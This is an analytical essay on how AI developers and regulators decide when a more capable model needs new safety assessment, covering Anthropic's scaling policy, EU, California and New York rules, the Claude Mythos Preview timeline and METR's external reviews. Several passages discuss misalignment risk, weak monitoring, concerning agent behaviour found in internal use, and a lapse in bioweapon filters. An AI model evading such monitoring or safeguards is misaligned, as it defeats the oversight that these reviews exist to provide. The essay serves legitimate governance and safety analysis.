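The main warning came from an independent study with nearly 800 participants, in which the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of plans for radiological attacks. The study concluded that the model was below Amazon's overall threshold for these weapons, but Amazon added filters and monitoring for the topic. A comparison based on the automated tests could not have detected the improvement, because those tests covered only chemistry and biology. The study does not show whether Nova Premier would have helped as much, so the ability may not have been new.

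Amazon then applied the results to Nova Act, its service for building AI agents that work in a web browser, without reporting separate tests. Nova Act runs on a customised version of Nova 2.0 Lite, and Krishna and colleagues call the evaluations "also indicative" of that version. This is a fair starting point because the two models share a base, but customisation may well improve an agent's ability to act on its own, which matters for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's framework, an agentic system can need its own assessment if it substantially raises the capability frontier.

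### Numbers and adjectives

The words "material", "meaningful" and "significant" have an advantage over a fixed margin because they let a company consider how close the old model was to danger. Anthropic's fourfold margin did not account for this unless Anthropic chose to tighten it. Google DeepMind asks whether a gain could undermine its reasons for thinking a model safe. Applied carefully, this test would require a new assessment after a tiny improvement near a threshold, but not after a large improvement far from one.

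Adjectives such as "notably more capable" also cover gains that are hard to convert into compute, and they go out of date less quickly than a score. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes a rule from Magic, a company that builds coding models, that would require dangerous-capability tests once a model scored more than 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Anyone with access to the model could check whether it had passed 50%, but the score would be a weaker sign of danger if developers trained their models specifically for the benchmark.

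Without a numerical limit, companies have no rule that can prove their decision wrong. The invented model Tern 4.2 gained seven points over Tern 4 on average and twelve in cyberattack. One employee could call this improvement material because of the cyberattack score, while another could call it immaterial because of the average. Under a limit of ten points in any domain, the second employee would be wrong, but Google DeepMind's and Amazon's wording allows either view. When a product is due, the view that allows an earlier release may be more tempting.

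The numbers that remain in Microsoft's policy count compute and months, which are easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A better rule might use a number as a minimum and leave staff free to test more, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did. None of the other four companies has published a rule of this kind for gains in capability:

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
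| **Reference model** | The capability frontier, or the model from which an update comes | Last version with a full assessment | The frontier, without named models | The released model before its update |
| **Domains** | Biology and chemistry, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | General ability, then sometimes specific dangers | Six general abilities | Weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research |
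| **Measure** | None named | General benchmarks and features of the model | Benchmarks on which the best models score below 70% | None named |
| **Margin** | A "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold | A "material" gain that could undermine the case for safety | "Frontier capabilities" | An update that could "meaningfully enhance" capabilities |
| **Who decides** | Safety Advisory Group, in unclear cases | Not named | Not named for the screen; executive officers for release | Not named for updates |

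## What do laws require, and when are other developers' models the yardstick?

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer's legal duties can depend on what its rivals have built. An EU code of practice reduces some of those duties for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed. California and New York require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and each "substantially modified" one. None of these laws sets a numerical margin for a gain in capability.

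### The most advanced models as the yardstick

The AI Act's strictest rules cover models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities at least equal to those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Their developers must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

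The Act uses training compute as a stand-in for comparing every model with the best in the world, which would be hard. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, and can change the threshold.

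According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a developer trying to rebut the presumption must show that the model poses no systemic risk, and good safeguards are not enough. The Commission has wide leeway to decide which models count as the most advanced.

The fixed limit and the moving definition cover increasingly different sets of models over time. Suppose the best models of one year take 10²⁵ operations to train, and progress then continues at the rates Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024. Three years later, the leading models would use about 74 times as much compute. A new model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ operations would be far behind them, but the presumption would still cover it. Better algorithms would also let a developer match the leading models of three years earlier with about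 5 × 10²³ operations, and the resulting model would fall outside the presumption.

*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research service, describes a more direct way to compare models. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical technique that finds the few combinations of benchmark scores that best account for the differences between models. The result resembles the general capability indices of Epoch AI and Anthropic. It would depend less than a compute limit on how a developer trained its model, but somebody would still have to decide how close a model must be to the top score to count as matching it.

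### Developers behind the leaders

The commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 define frontier AI in almost the same way, as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Such a definition keeps up with the industry without anyone having to revise it. But the level at which a model becomes dangerous does not rise when rivals improve. Suppose the Tern company's models become able to guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's network at a score of 140 on some general index:

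| | Best model in the world | Tern's newest model | Matches the frontier? | Past the dangerous level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 135 | 135 | Yes | No |
| Second year | 155 | 145 | No | Yes |

A rule based only on the frontier would cover Tern's harmless model and exempt its dangerous one. Tern could reasonably defend the exemption if a better model is freely available without safeguards, because attackers could use that one instead. But if the better model's developer blocks requests for help with attacks, Tern's model may be the most capable one an attacker can use.

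EU law offers some protection against this. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission acknowledges that models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example because many people use them or because of the scaffolding around them. The compute presumption would probably cover many such models, and the Commission could designate others.

Developers also often lack the information they need to compare their models with other companies' models. A company can run benchmarks on its rivals' released models, but the rivals may get better results with their own prompts and tools, and the company cannot test models that rivals keep in-house. The Act refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, which suggests that undocumented capabilities would not count.

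The security rules in the EU's code of practice also compare a developer's model with other companies' models. Developers who sign the code need not follow these rules for a model that is inferior to at least one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. If open models trail the best closed ones by nine months, the rules could stop applying to a closed model about nine months after its release, even though the model hasn't changed. The exemption depends on what "inferior" means, because a model that is weaker overall might still be worth stealing for its skill in virology.

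Meta used other models to judge how dangerous a new one was. Its *Frontier AI Framework* set thresholds by how far a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. A model would not meet that test if attackers could do the same with a rival's model or an ordinary search engine. The framework reached version 1.1 in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). This approach avoids attributing harm to a model when the harm would happen anyway, but it also means that one company's careless release can make the next company's equally dangerous model look acceptable.

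### Using rivals to justify a risk

After finding that a model is dangerous, a developer can also argue that releasing it adds little risk because other companies' models already pose the same risk. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. Unlike a comparative screen, which affects whether the company runs the tests, this analysis affects whether it releases the model despite the results.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy allows this argument under certain conditions. If Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, its Risk Report must also cover:

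- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- the benefits of keeping its models in use or developing better ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

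The trouble with the marginal-risk argument is that every developer can make it at once. If five companies sell models that give attackers the same help, each can correctly argue that withdrawing its own model would change little, and all five models stay on sale. Anthropic's conditions make the argument public and harder to approve, but they do not limit how much risk it can justify.

Anthropic also has commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed its threshold for automating or dramatically accelerating AI research:

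- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed until it has that argument or loses its lead.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their protection and delay until it can.
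- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do at least as well, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Neither promise to delay therefore binds Anthropic if even one competitor is close behind and lacks strong safety measures, because one promise requires Anthropic to have a clear lead and the other requires all its competitors to have such measures. The policy says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not commit it to doing so.

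These conditions are no longer hypothetical. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently said it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The article also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that leading American AI companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, Anthropic would find it hard to show that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

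Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a similar clause. If a rival released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements in that field. It first had to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's marginal risk rules set no such minimum for safeguards, though a minimum just above the least careful developer's may be very low.

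### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" route

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the Act's duties into detailed steps. Signing it is voluntary, and following it helps a developer show that it complies with the Act but is not conclusive proof. Its safety and security chapter contains the most precise comparison rule now in use, which reduces some duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

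A developer compares models separately for each risk. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. A model can therefore qualify for lighter treatment on manipulation but not on cyberattacks.

The developer starts by choosing a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

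1. It was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment, its developer found the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

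The second condition practically limits the choice to a company's own models. Under the Code, a developer counts as knowing enough about its own models, but it counts as knowing enough about another company's model only if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. EU law therefore rarely lets a developer rely on a rival's safety assessment, even though it uses rivals' models to determine who is at the frontier.

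Under the first condition, an older model can serve as a reference even if it never went through the Code's assessment. This exception becomes less useful as models improve, because a new model is allowed to score only marginally higher than its reference.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. After looking for possible risks, the developer foresees no way for the model to cause harm that is materially different from those of the reference model.
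2. On every relevant lightweight benchmark, it scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference in design, abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there is no other reason to think that the risk has increased.

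Developers must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, so a developer could not rely on an old test that both models pass easily.

This is far stricter than Anthropic's old fourfold margin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below that margin despite a large gain on a coding test. A gain that large on a relevant test would almost certainly rule out the EU route. Claude Opus 4.8 is a closer case, because it slightly outperformed the generally stronger Claude Mythos Preview on one biological prediction task. Under the Code, Anthropic would have to argue that such a gain was within the margin of error or too minor to increase the risk.

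The third condition covers dangers that a comparison of scores would miss. A new model fails this condition if it has the same abilities as the old one but is easier to trick into misusing them. If SplxAI's results for GPT-4.1's safeguards were correct, it would have been questionable whether the model met this condition.

A model that passes is exempt from four duties, most of them concerning outside scrutiny:

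| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | Qualified outside evaluators must test each systemic risk, if the developer can find any | Not required for the risks on which it qualifies |
| Research access after release | Outside evaluators get free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for the risks on which it qualifies |
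| Six-monthly updates | Required for the developer's most capable models | Not required if it qualifies on every identified risk |
| Public summary of the risk report | Required where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Not required |

This can save substantial time, since the Code regards at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The developer must still do its own risk assessment before releasing the model, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and send the AI Office a report that explains why both models meet their conditions. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, by contrast, a model below the margin needed no further testing.

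The talk *The EU Code of Practice* illustrates the route with Anthropic's three sizes of model. A company might train Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time, show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and apply similar safeguards to Sonnet. As with Opus 4.8, the inference is from a stronger model to a weaker one. It would be less reliable if the smaller model had unusual training in a dangerous field.

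Small gains could still add up. The Code does not expressly bar a developer from using a similarly safe model as the next reference once it has assessed that model and submitted a report, so it could disregard a minor gain at each step. But the Code's margin is so narrow that a large gain would take many releases, and each report would give the AI Office a chance to object.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. For each model that relied on it, the developer then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the work it skipped. Those models may stay on the market in the meantime, unless the developer finds that their own risks are unacceptable.

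The Code also requires a developer to update its report after a model's assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Examples include further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer. If the developer made the change deliberately and plans to release it, it must complete a new full assessment before doing so. Google DeepMind's policy uses a similar test, but under EU law the assessment concerns a regulator as well as the company.

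### Modified models in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning.

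SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a model has been "substantially modified" enough to need a report, but the law sets no measure itself. One company could count any ten-point gain on a cyberattack test as substantial, while another could count only a new round of large-scale training. The public can still read each company's rule and complain if the company breaks it.

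The compute limit leaves less room for argument about new models. Under SB 53, OpenAI's defence that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would depend on how much compute its training took. The law requires a report for any model above the limit, even if it is weaker than the company's best, but not for models below it, however capable they are.

New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it closer to California's law, has a matching rule for substantially modified models. As signed, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which Anthropic supported, according to Amodei.

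Congress could override these state laws. Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) agrees with him on this point and argues that states must be able to respond to events.

The lead lawmakers behind three state laws want developers to do more than those laws require. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe caused by building highly capable systems before solving the problems of alignment and safety.

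### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for a federal law. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Developers would have to wait before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could extend it.

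Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for such research. Amodei calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the gap between the two figures to commercial pressure. Amodei argued that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

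In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated how much time the proposal would gain. He assumed that a wait of 60 to 90 days applied to every improvement, however small, from January 2027. His model then predicted that the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. With a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from very wide ranges.

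If the rule covered only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, the delay would probably be shorter, and how much shorter would depend on the margin. Suppose a company produces a new version every 20 days, each with 1.3 times the effective compute of the last, and that a fourfold gain counts as significant:

| What the company compares each version with | Which versions wait 60 days |
|---|---|
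| Nothing, because every version must wait | All of them, so research always uses a model at least 60 days old |
| The last version that served a waiting period | The sixth is the first to wait, after a total gain of about 4.8 times |
| The version just before it | None |

Under the last rule, developers could keep improving their models indefinitely without a waiting period. A workable definition therefore has to keep the reference model fixed until another model has gone through a waiting period, much as Anthropic's 2025 policy kept it fixed until the next full assessment.

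The law would also have to specify whose models to compare against. If the standard were the best model in the world, a company that was catching up could use a model far stronger than its earlier ones to develop the next one without waiting, as long as a rival was still ahead. The feedback loop that worries Amodei can still happen inside that company. A better reference would be the strongest model the company already uses for its own research.

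General capability is probably the wrong measure for this purpose. A model that is much better at biology may do nothing to speed up AI research, whereas a small overall gain could let a model run experiments without supervision for the first time. Regulators would do better to compare how well the two models do AI research, but Anthropic's tests of that skill were largely saturated by spring 2026. Regulators would need harder tasks, or evidence from trials in which the new model does research under controlled conditions and the company does not use the results. Such trials would take up part of the waiting period.

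## Who makes the determination, when, and who can check it?

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides whether a new model changes the company's published account of its risks. The policy sets no deadline for this decision, and Anthropic does not have to announce it if the officer decides that nothing has changed. Outsiders can usually check these decisions only afterwards, using whatever information the company gives them.

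### The decision inside Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, specialists in each kind of risk assess the models and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report and the internal comments after that decision. Their approval is required only if marginal risk plays a major role in the argument for going ahead.

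Anthropic generally follows the same steps for a model that arrives between Risk Reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists these steps as tests, internal feedback and a determination by the officer. The rule refers only to a model that "we determine" is significantly more capable. The officer also makes judgement calls on interpreting the policy, so the same person can decide what "significantly" means and whether a model meets that standard.

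Employees are the main check on the officer. Anthropic gives the final, unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 of them, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously or by name. They can send a report of a breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and if it concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. These arrangements work best for decisions that appear in a Risk Report. If the officer decides in March that a model is not significantly more capable, most staff may not see anything in writing about the decision until the summer.

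The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power than its role in this procedure suggests. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its stock market listing, describes the trustees as financially disinterested, with general authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust can also require an outside review of a Risk Report. But replacing directors is a drastic way to dispute whether one model is notably more capable than another, and the trustees would first have to learn of the disagreement.

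About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside party to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover the substance of Anthropic's decisions, so a reviewer could find that an analysis came out 40 days after a determination instead of 30, but not that the determination was wrong.

### When the answer is no

OpenAI gives more of this work to a committee, the Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind does not specify in its framework who decides whether a capability gain is material, so an outsider who disagrees with a decision does not know whose judgement to question.

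None of the three companies has promised to publish every negative decision, but outsiders often learn of one if the model is released. Anthropic stated in July that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. An OpenAI spokesperson told a reporter that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, but OpenAI published no system card to support that conclusion.

The public may never learn of a negative decision about an internal model, because outsiders may not know that the model exists. The next Risk Report may not mention the model either. It has to cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model's risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report, or if the company uses the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the model is not used for such research, a negative decision means that Anthropic does not have to do the early analysis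 or include the model in the regular report.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The first test of the new rules came on the day they took effect.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Version 3.0 takes effect, and Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview |
| Several weeks before 7 April | Outside partners begin using the model |
| 2 April | Version 3.1 of the policy comes out |
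| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and publishes its system card and an analysis of its alignment risks |

The most capable model covered in the February Risk Report, which accompanied version 3.0, was Claude Opus 4.6; the report did not cover Mythos Preview. In the April system card, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "significantly more capable" than Opus 4.6, the wording of its own rule. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

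One of Anthropic's reasons for trusting a new model is that earlier, similar models did not turn out to have dangerous hidden goals. In that update, Anthropic gave this reason less weight because Mythos Preview was further ahead of its predecessor than earlier releases had been of theirs. Staff had also found errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think these errors posed a significant safety risk with this model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable future models.

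Anthropic ran a new 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic was most worried about long tasks on networked systems, which are hard to reproduce in a short test. The review was still useful, but a decision made when it ended would have rested on much weaker evidence than one made in April.

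*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a forum post, argues that the April analysis was probably late. It makes two separate arguments and presents the one about outside partners as the stronger.

Version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish a discussion of a significantly more capable model when it "publicly" deployed the model. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, citing the large increase in its capabilities, and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations received access. In the system card, Anthropic cited the rule for released models as a reason for publishing its analysis, which suggests that it regarded the April release as a public deployment. But Anthropic said in its announcement that many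 partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

The post's author saw no principled way to define "public" that included the 40 organisations but excluded the launch partners, whose software runs much of the internet. The author thinks the natural boundary is between use inside Anthropic and use anywhere else, which would make the analysis due when the first partner got access.

The best defence came from a commenter outside Anthropic, who took "public deployment" to mean one that a member of the general public could use. No such deployment had taken place, so the rule did not yet require anything. The commenter suggested that the passage in the system card might have come from an earlier card, or from a draft written when Anthropic still planned a general release. The author found this reasonable but noted that the policy would then not cover a limited release to outside companies.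 Another commenter disagreed, arguing that Anthropic should not be able to retreat to a weaker reading of a commitment it had made ambiguous.

The dispute is over the meaning of "public", which Anthropic had not defined. If it means open to everyone, this rule did not require the analysis that Anthropic published. If it means outside the company, the analysis was several weeks late. 7 April would be exactly the right date only if access for the 40 organisations counted as public and access for the launch partners did not. That reading is the hardest to justify, and even then the date would be wrong if any of the 40 had received access earlier.

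### A 30-day clock without a fixed start

The author was much less sure about the argument from internal use. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had 30 days to publish after determining that an internal model could pose significant risks "above and beyond" those of its public models. Staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks by 7 April, but whether that was too long depends on when Anthropic made the determination. The dates below count the day of the determination as the first of the 30, as the author did:

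| Day of the determination | Analysis due | Result on 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 25 March | 13 days late |
| 8 March | 6 April | One day late |
| 9 March | 7 April | On time |
| No determination | No date | Nothing due |

Outsiders do not know which row applies. The policy did not require Anthropic to make the determination before staff began using the model, or by any later date. Nor did it require the company to publish the date of the determination. Because the publication deadline ran from that date, a company could use a model for months, make its determination, publish 29 days later and still be on time.

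It is also unclear whether Mythos Preview met the condition. For chemical and biological weapons and for automated research, Anthropic's published conclusions suggest it thought the model did not. Sabotage by a misaligned model is harder to judge because Anthropic rated that risk as higher than before. The author asked Claude Opus 4.6, which concluded that the model should probably have counted, partly because Anthropic had analysed the ways it might cause harm at such length. The author did not accept that reason, since a company has to analyse a risk to find out whether it has increased. The author also thought "significant" could refer to a large absolute increase, in which case a very low risk could double without meeting the condition.

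The model would have counted automatically if Anthropic had been using it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic wrote in its risk update that it used Mythos Preview "extensively as an autonomous agent", including in research and development. The author guessed that Anthropic would not call this fully autonomous research, but thought the opposite view was fairly plausible.

Anthropic has a fair reason to start the 30-day publication period at the determination rather than at first use. Some of the evidence about a model's risks comes from using it, as the monitored use of Mythos Preview showed, so a company that had to publish 30 days after first use might do so before it understood the model. But Anthropic could also set a deadline for the determination. The author wanted it to decide before internal use begins, because the tests that inform the decision, such as those for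 sabotage, concern internal use. Anthropic could make that decision provisional and revise it when new evidence came in.

Version 3.4 still starts the 30-day period at the determination and does not define "publicly deploy". It would be better to start the period at an event an auditor could verify, such as a model becoming available to most of the developer's employees. METR recorded that date for each model in its later work at Anthropic, which gave it a date even for models that never went on sale.

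The author did not think the timing much changed the chance of a catastrophe, but worried that Anthropic might fail to follow a simple checklist. If a company rushes or overlooks a question as easy as whether a release is public, its staff may do worse on harder questions, when they have less time and AI systems are doing more of the work.

### Unreleased models in the August Risk Report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low and disclosed Model 2, an unreleased system it had no plans to sell. Model 2 was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, though worse in some areas, so anyone who followed only Anthropic's releases would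 have been wrong about which of its models was the strongest.

Claude Opus 5 came out between those two dates, so readers had to rely on its system card. An internal model that staff started using on 16 July could have gone unmentioned until the following report, up to six months later, unless Anthropic determined that it posed significantly greater risks.

When a Risk Report covers internal models that staff started using since the last report, Anthropic must also explain how it made each decision to use them and whether that decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. This is useful for a case like Mythos Preview, where the worst behaviour appeared after the review, although the reader depends on Anthropic's account of its own mistakes.

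In August, that account was fairly candid. Anthropic disclosed that its filters against requests for help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. A policy that divides use into public and internal does not clearly cover contractors or the early partners for Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot that it did not have to. His one condition was that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

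### METR's reviews

An outside reader needs access to Anthropic's evidence to test that condition. The policy guarantees a full external review only if a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model (one that has crossed the AI research threshold) and has had so much cut from its public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic has let METR examine its work more often than the policy requires.

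In its May review of the February report, METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. But it found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed if it had had nothing else to go on. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, which Anthropic did not have when it made its decision. This evidence included METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

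In August, METR also checked Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR had the benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one staff member, and ten working days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the internal version of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models could not yet do enough damage, less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing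 non-public examples, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any of their conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication check. The review is good evidence that METR could criticise Anthropic in public under these terms, but weaker evidence about the next review, because a company with a veto may use it only when the findings are bad enough.

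METR had much more access for the two reviews it published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models. It could examine Anthropic's measurements of those models but did not repeat them.

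One of the two reviews compared the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" correctly describes 1.97, but it doesn't show how close that figure is to the threshold of two.

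In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. They also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant as an early warning, but most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

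In its other review, METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The review's best-known figure, 1.9, is the growth in AECI scores since October 2025 relative to the earlier trend, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It measures the models' progress from all causes, although Mowshowitz described it as the factor by which AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 for the relative growth, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

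These ranges include two, so even with unusual access METR could not tell from the scores alone whether progress had doubled. Adding recent internal models did raise the estimate, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With only the public models, a reader could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

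The public cannot follow most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to state its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions, and list important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what kinds of evidence are missing, but have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

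### The November determination

Five days later, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. Under its policy, this happens if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research. A doubling means two years of normal progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic must compare the pace with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

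The determination appeared in the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how the company revised one paragraph over about two weeks:

| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had in the past failed to notice one until afterwards, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
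| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

In the last of these filings, Anthropic said it based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also did not think the model was close to replacing its research staff.

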